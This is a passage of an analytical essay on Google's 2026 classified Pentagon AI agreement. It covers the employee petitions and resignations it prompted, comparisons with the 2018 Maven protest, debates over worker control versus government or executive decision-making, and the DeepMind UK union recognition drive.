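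Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research institute LawAI, thought Google's terms were more permissive than OpenAI's. OpenAI's contract seemed to contain a real guarantee against some kinds of domestic surveillance, and Google's did not. Google also had to remove technical safeguards that stopped the government from doing something lawful. Bullock cautioned that OpenAI had published only part of its contract, so other clauses might undo the guarantee. Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist who had spent two months trying to prevent Google's deal, called it "shameful".

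Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the US military. On May 1 the Pentagon named Google as one of eight companies with agreements covering AI on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

The protest was far smaller than the one over Maven, relative to the size of the company. Nearly 5,000 people eventually signed the Maven letter, about 5 percent of the 98,771 employees Alphabet reported at the end of 2018. The 600 signatures of late April were about 0.3 percent of the roughly 190,000 employees Alphabet had at the end of 2025. A DeepMind researcher told Fortune in early May that the total had reached around a thousand, or about 0.5 percent. The organizers would have needed about 9,600 signatures to match the Maven letter's share of employees. The comparison is a little unfair, because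 the Maven letter circulated for months before Google gave in.

Some employees left instead. Liguori stopped working the day after news of the deal broke, using up sick leave and holiday. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) calls this a "personal sick-out". Turner quit. In June, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* (Collins, 2026) reported that René Mayrhofer, a Google director who worked on Android's security, was leaving over the Pentagon contracts. Andreas Kirsch, another DeepMind researcher, resigned in early October, and Liguori formally resigned on October 20.

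In Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026), which quotes a BBC report at length, a DeepMind employee who had stayed warned that many motivated people might leave, but that there was "a pipeline of people" early in their careers who could replace them. If managers agree, resignations like these don't worry them much.

The people who left did help win one concession. Liguori had spoken to reporters despite a contract that barred her for life from criticizing Google, and other DeepMind staff were challenging the same clause. They warned that it could silence concerns about AI safety, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). Google first offered easier terms to new hires. In November, Breese reports, an executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against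 people who criticized it after leaving. Google gave up little and upset no customer, much as when it let the Maven contract run out.

### Why the outcome was different

Laura Nolan thinks layoffs and cost-cutting have weakened employees. She also says companies want to move money into AI and believe it may replace engineers. The anonymous DeepMind researcher likewise says automation has made protest harder. Layoffs and automation would both reduce an ordinary engineer's leverage by making managers less worried about replacing them, and there's no good way to tell from the Google case which mattered more. Neither explains much about the scientists who build Gemini, because rival labs were still keen to hire them. Turner turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team after he left.

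The loss of the old forums is probably the main reason so few people signed. Employees could still organize without them, but they reached far fewer people. Google never clearly told its staff that it was negotiating the deal or had signed it, and some employees didn't know about the letter. In 2018 most of the company had found out about Maven from a post on the internal social network. Turner had to be more careful, because he understood that Google frowned on organizing in its large channels. In February he posted a message in a DeepMind discussion channel urging the company to stand with Anthropic, noted which of the 125 or so people had reacted with a heart, and wrote to them privately about a petition. With help from some friends, he got about 250 signatures in a day or two.

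A low number doesn't explain why Google ignored the letter, though, because only 900 people protested about the Assistant temps in 2019, and they got a promise of better pay for contractors across the country. The outcomes differed because the two groups asked for different things. Better pay for contractors costs money, but no customer was demanding that Google refuse it.

Google could also point out that refusing would not have kept AI off the Pentagon's classified networks, since OpenAI and xAI had already agreed to supply it. I don't think this explains much, because Google's managers could have said something similar in 2018, when Microsoft and Amazon were also working with the military. The rivals' agreements probably did weaken the threat to quit, since an employee who objected to this kind of contract now had fewer leading labs to move to.

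The government's treatment of Anthropic is a better explanation. Google does a lot of business with federal agencies and has faced antitrust cases from the Justice Department, so it had far more to lose than one contract. When Turner warned senior colleagues about these pressures in March, they assured him that leadership shared his concerns and would not sign.

Fear of retaliation doesn't fully explain Google's decision. Even if it feared the Pentagon, Google could have asked for terms as strict as those the Pentagon had already accepted from OpenAI, but on Bullock's reading it got weaker ones. Google had also dropped its pledge against AI for weapons in February 2025, a year before the ultimatum. The threat made refusal risky, but Google's management had already moved toward military work, and its employees weren't putting enough pressure on it to win even the concessions that OpenAI had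 made.

### Turner and Jeff Dean

Turner had never expected a mass petition to stop the deal. He thought Google had hardened itself against petitions and sit-ins, and that it wouldn't care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit. He reasoned that a few people who are very hard to replace drive most of the work in AI. Ten of them, or perhaps only one, might be enough to change Pichai's mind.

Turner had in mind Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of the Gemini project, who joined when the company had about 30 employees. In 2018 Dean signed a pledge not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner concluded that this pledge already committed Dean to leaving if Google signed an "all lawful use" deal. He addressed the petition with 250 signatures to Dean to show him that he had support. In March he also helped persuade Dean to sign a court brief backing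 Anthropic, and Dean became the only Google executive to publicly break the company's silence.

Turner wanted Dean to have something specific to ask for, so he took vacation days to write 25 pages of proposed contract terms and oversight rules. A review body would advise on military contracts, and if Google overruled it, a yearly report would disclose this to the company's AI staff. At lunch on March 17, Turner proposed that Dean head the body, but Dean didn't take him up on it. Turner then sent the plan to Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind. Hassabis referred it to two senior policy staff, but Turner had received no assessment from them when Google signed.

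Dean left Google that summer, although Pichai tried to keep him. No public evidence connects his departure to the Pentagon, but Turner still welcomed it as a way of keeping the 2018 pledge.

Turner and Tarnoff both think employees have leverage because management fears losing people it can't easily replace, but they disagree about how many such people there are. Turner's view has some support from Pichai's remark after Maven that he had listened to the people who actually build AI. Turner's view also has a practical advantage. He pointed out that if a plan depends on several senior people threatening to leave together, the company can offer large retention bonuses to a few of them and the rest will lose their nerve.

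But the attempt with Dean doesn't show whether one scientist could have stopped the deal, because nobody outside Google knows whether he threatened to resign. Turner guesses that he didn't, because the contract has no binding limits and Turner would expect a threat from Dean to have produced some. That reasoning assumes Dean's threat would have worked, which is the question at issue. Dean did later leave, but Google had signed months earlier, so his departure doesn't answer the question either.

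Building a movement around someone as valuable as Dean has another problem. That person is also likely to be an executive with a lot of stock, so employees would depend on the colleague who most resembles an owner, and they would have no way to make that colleague act. A petition with thousands of signatures is harder to organize, but it doesn't require any particular employee to be brave.

### The Pentagon's memory of Maven

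In March 2026, the New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials were still reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven after employees protested in 2018. The court brief for Anthropic made them more worried. A former official told the newspaper that some in the administration feared Google might sign a broad agreement and then back out again.

By showing once that they could make Google abandon a contract, employees made it a riskier supplier, and for a time that seems to have slowed the negotiations. Tarnoff doesn't describe this kind of leverage. It may also have worked against the employees in the end, because a company that customers suspect of giving in to its staff has a reason to accept permissive terms and to tell everyone it is proud of the work. There is no direct evidence that Google reasoned this way, but it would help explain why the company accepted weaker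 limits than OpenAI did.

Google pulled out of a Pentagon drone-swarm contest, apparently after an internal ethics review. So it still turns down some military work when the purpose is obvious in advance. Under the classified deal, Google may have nothing comparable to review, because it has agreed to supply Gemini without knowing each way the Pentagon will use it.

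## Who should decide what AI is used for

Google's employees showed in 2018 that they could push the company out of a contract, and Tarnoff thinks they should have that power. He finds the same demand in campaigns as different as the Maven letter and a climate walkout that Amazon employees led in September 2019. He calls it worker control, meaning more say for employees over their conditions, how their workplace is run and what they are asked to build.

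Tarnoff is writing about workplaces, and he ends this part of his argument by saying that workers can help make them more democratic by asserting more control. He doesn't say how a society should govern AI, so any broader conclusion about AI is an inference from his argument. But his main example is an AI project, and if employees should have had a say over Maven, it is hard to see why they shouldn't have one over Gemini.

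### What worker control could mean

Amazon employees petitioned Jeff Bezos to let them choose what they build and to give them "a say in how it is used." That could mean several things:

- management consults employees before it decides;
- an individual can refuse to work on a project without being punished for it;
- employees as a group can veto a contract;
- employees choose one or more of the company's directors.

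Management gives up little by consulting workers, because it can ignore what they say. Google held long meetings about Maven while the work went on. Alex Turner proposed a stronger form of consultation at DeepMind, a review body with seven seats, two of them for Google's cloud business. It could have delayed a contract by at most ten days, but otherwise it could only have advised.

A right to refuse protects a person's conscience, but the company can give the work to someone else. Microsoft offered something like this right in October 2018, when it said it would support employees who wanted to move to other projects. The right is also less useful for Gemini than it was for Maven. In 2018 an engineer could ask to be kept off the drone software, but an engineer who improves Gemini today improves it for every customer, including the Pentagon.

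The Maven letter's signatories wanted Google to give up warfare technology altogether, which was close to asking for a veto. The organizers of the 2018 walkout wanted an employee representative on the board. The other directors could outvote one representative, and Google's founders have long held a majority of the shareholder votes. Still, an employee director, unlike most of the staff, might have heard about Maven or the classified deal before Google signed.

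Tarnoff doesn't choose among these options. The choice matters because most objections to worker control apply to the veto and have little force against a right to refuse.

### The argument from profit

Tarnoff argues that, whatever executives' personal values, the need to make a profit creates incentives and constraints that "strongly favor, and sometimes absolutely enforce, certain behaviors." Some profitable products hurt people, so executives will sometimes build them. He draws partly on Meredith Whittaker, who said that the harm falls on a fairly predictable group and that the victims of the drone war resembled the people Google paid least. He thinks the cause is structural, so appealing to an executive's conscience won't fix it. But companies need people to build these products, and those people can refuse together. He concludes that only organized workers can push back on the profit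 motive.

The word "only" is too strong. Reporters, privacy staff and members of Congress all helped to stop Dragonfly. Anthropic's management refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026 at great risk to its business, so profit doesn't always settle the matter even for executives. (A reputation for caution may be worth money to Anthropic too, but it was a very expensive way to protect one.)

Employees also have a stake in the profits. Engineers own stock, and a company they controlled would still need customers. This is one reason Tarnoff wants the lowest-paid workers to lead the movement.

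A harder problem is that the people most affected by a drone program don't work at Google. Tarnoff points out that some employees belong to communities a technology might be used against. Many who feared a Muslim registry, for example, were immigrants. Such employees are probably quicker to notice a danger, but people in Yemen and Gaza didn't choose them as representatives.

A weaker version of the argument still holds. The people who build a system often understand what it can do before outsiders have heard of it, and most of them gain less from any one contract than the executives who sign it. Giving them some say adds a check that would otherwise be missing, though it doesn't follow that they should make the final decision.

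### Elected governments

A rival answer is that elected governments should decide, since voters can remove a government whose defense policy they dislike but have no such power over a few thousand engineers. Robert Work, who set up Maven while he was deputy defense secretary, complained that the protesters thought about the lives the software might help take but not those it might save. He also found it hard to accept that Google would refuse the Pentagon while running an AI research center in China.

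Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made the democratic case most clearly in February 2019, after employees objected to a contract to supply the US Army with augmented-reality headsets. He told CNN that Microsoft would not "withhold technology from institutions that we have elected in democracies".

Google made a different argument for its classified deal. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026) quotes Google spokeswoman Jenn Crider, who said in April that the company was proud to join "a broad consortium" of companies supporting national security. She said Google still supported a "consensus" between industry and government against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without proper human oversight. Her argument relies mostly on what other companies were doing and has little to do with voters.

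Employees can reply to Nadella that refusing to do a job is different from forbidding others to do it. The government can still hire someone else. After Google left Maven, much of the work went to Palantir, the data company that tech workers had picketed in January 2017. Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that in February 2024 the US military used Maven's software to help find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria. That May, Palantir won a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, and a year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to almost $1.3 billion. Google's share of the original deal had been about $15 million.

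So the employees did not overrule the government, which also means they did not stop what they objected to. A refusal that has little effect on what the military can do is easy to defend as democratic, but it does little for the people living under the drones. If the effect is large, the engineers really are making defense policy.

The protest may instead have had some influence on the Pentagon's rules for AI. Tarnoff writes that the Pentagon launched ethics initiatives to defuse dissent in the industry. In February 2020, the Defense Department adopted a set of ethical principles for AI. Tarnoff is suspicious of such initiatives. But if the protest helped bring them about, an elected government changed its rules after a public argument, which is how critics of the protest would want such a dispute to be settled.

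The reply to Nadella is weaker now than it was in 2018, because many companies could write software to recognize trucks in drone footage, but only a few can build a model like Gemini. When employees of Google and OpenAI urged their companies in February 2026 to refuse the Pentagon's terms together, they were trying to leave the Pentagon without an easy alternative. If they had succeeded, the staff of a few companies would have imposed limits on the military that Congress had not. That should bother people who believe in elected government, even if they like the limits.

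However, "any lawful use" isn't a policy that voters chose either. It covers everything that Congress hasn't prohibited, and Turner pointed out that lawmakers wrote the surveillance laws without AI in mind. The democratic case is also weaker at DeepMind's headquarters in London, where most of the staff presumably can't vote in American elections. An election gives a government the authority to make laws and buy weapons, but it doesn't oblige a particular researcher to help. That is a good argument for an individual right to refuse, but a much less convincing one for a veto.

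### Company leaders and their principles

After Maven, Google's answer was that its leaders would decide, within published rules. Its AI Principles of June 2018 ruled out, among other applications, weapons whose main purpose was to injure people and surveillance that violated international norms. DeepMind's founders had sold the company to Google in 2014 on the condition that the military would not use its technology. On February 4, 2025, Demis Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing that Google had dropped its bans on such weapons and surveillance. By Turner's account, Google now asks whether a project's benefits "substantially outweigh" its harms, and Hassabis has insisted that the principles haven't changed.

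There is a reasonable case for trusting leaders to decide what AI is used for. They can know things about a contract that they can't tell the whole staff, and a fixed rule may forbid something useful, such as missile defense. Hassabis also argues that Google needs to work with governments so that democratic values prevail.

Hassabis's own experience made him doubt formal controls. He once tried to give DeepMind a separate legal structure with a semi-independent board, but Sundar Pichai refused. Hassabis came to believe that such a board would probably fail "when it came to the crunch", and that mutual trust and involvement in decisions would work better. Boards do sometimes fail in this way, as when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days.

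Turner answered that a person at the table faces the same pressure as a board, but also owns stock in the company, has friends among its executives and has a self-image tied to it. He thought a principle should bind people before a hard case arrives, so that they can't argue their way around it. Andreas Kirsch, who also resigned from DeepMind, objected that "Trust is not Governance".

Turner concedes that Hassabis may have prevented something worse, which outsiders can't check. But the results so far are poor, because the classified deal's ethical terms aren't binding and Google can't weigh the harms of uses it won't hear about. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a commentary on Turner's resignation, calls the history of DeepMind's promise "a cautionary tale."

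Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Hassabis called for a US body that could screen the most advanced models and coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew. The commentary compares it to FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers, but this body would sit within the US government. Screening models wouldn't necessarily give it control over what the military does with them afterwards. It would also be part of the same government that had punished Anthropic for setting limits.

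### Two difficulties for worker control

The first difficulty is that employees disagree. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology surveyed AI professionals in US industry in 2020 and found that most were positive or neutral about working on Pentagon-funded AI projects. They were more willing when the project had humanitarian uses. If Google's employees had voted on the Maven contract in 2018, they might well have kept it.

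What Tarnoff calls the "tech right" was also active on Google's internal forums. In July 2017 the engineer James Damore used company mailing lists to circulate a memo attacking Google's diversity programs. After it leaked and Google fired him, his supporters outside the company harassed employees who had argued against him. If workers had controlled Google, the employees who agreed with Damore would have had votes too.

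Tarnoff wants more democratic workplaces and fewer harmful products, and his essay tends to treat these as the same goal. The Maven campaign worked because a determined minority made itself hard for Google to ignore. About 95 percent of employees never signed the letter. This is a legitimate way to press a demand, but it isn't workplace democracy, and an employee vote could have gone the other way.

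The other difficulty is that the pressure in 2026 came from the state as well as the market. The Pentagon could have called Anthropic a supply chain risk whoever controlled the company. Employees who depended on it for their wages might have given in sooner than a wealthy founder. Or they might have held out longer, since they could have threatened to quit if management accepted the terms. We can't tell from Tarnoff's argument about profit which is more likely.

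### The union drive at Google DeepMind

Employees at DeepMind in London are now trying to get a formal say through a trade union. Their campaign began in February 2025, after Google dropped the weapons pledge. In early May 2026 two British unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite, asked Google to recognize them as representatives of DeepMind's UK staff.

The request followed a vote with 98 percent in favor. The voters were CWU members at DeepMind, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. Fortune (2026) reported that employees in general had not voted, and that recognition would cover around 1,000 people. Union members can be expected to want their union recognized, so the result is weak evidence of what the rest of the staff want.

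The employees leading the drive want Google to back out of its contracts with the US and Israeli militaries. CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) adds demands for an individual right of moral refusal and an independent ethics oversight body, both of which would outlast any one contract. So the campaign seeks something close to a veto over military work as well as a right to refuse it.

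Google turned down voluntary recognition in May. A spokesperson said the request was "to bargain collectively on pay, hours and holiday", according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). The company offered talks through Acas, a state-backed conciliation service. Reuters reported that this opened a window of 20 working days, which the two sides could extend. The talks failed. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, said Google had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google said it had acted in good faith and listened to employees on both sides.

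On November 12 the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that can order an employer to recognize a union. Ten days earlier, Stan (2026) had reported in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* that Google would let a different union, Prospect, recruit at its UK offices, after a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces. This permission doesn't oblige Google to bargain with anyone.

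Since April 2026, the law has also made it easier for unions to win recognition. They no longer have to show in advance that most of the staff are likely to support them. According to *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026), they also need only a majority of the votes cast, and no longer need the support of at least 40 percent of everyone covered. With 1,200 people eligible, the old rule required 480 votes in favor. Now, if 601 of them vote, 301 votes are enough.

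The organizers told Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, that they hoped more than half of the office would vote, which is a bigger turnout than the law requires. They also said that management had at first tried to put people off by calling unions undemocratic. A high turnout would be a good answer to that claim.

Winning the ballot would not give employees a say over military contracts. The Central Arbitration Committee's guidance, *Statutory Recognition*, says recognition gives a union the right to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, and that the employer may also have to consult it about training. The *Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992* allows the two sides to add other subjects only if both agree. Google is already arguing that employees can't use bargaining to decide which contracts and technologies they work on, and it seems right about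 what the law obliges it to discuss. Even on pay, the law requires an employer to negotiate but not to accept the union's terms.

The union could still press for more. Sofia Liguori, who supported the drive before she resigned, told Steinhorn that AI companies "cannot afford strikes" because their systems need constant maintenance, though she said a strike wasn't close. British law mainly protects strikes over employment matters, so a strike to make Google drop a customer could be legally risky. A right of moral refusal is easier to present as a condition of employment, so it is the more realistic of the union's demands, but it would leave the Pentagon contract in place.

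The committee must first check that at least 10 percent of the staff concerned belong to the unions. It normally has ten working days to accept or reject an application, but can take longer. If Google then disputes which employees the unions should represent, the next steps could run into January 2027. Once the committee accepts the application, the same unions can't submit another for the same group of staff for three years. Steinhorn wrote on December 1 that the vote would come "soon", and the organizers have told colleagues to expect it in the coming months.
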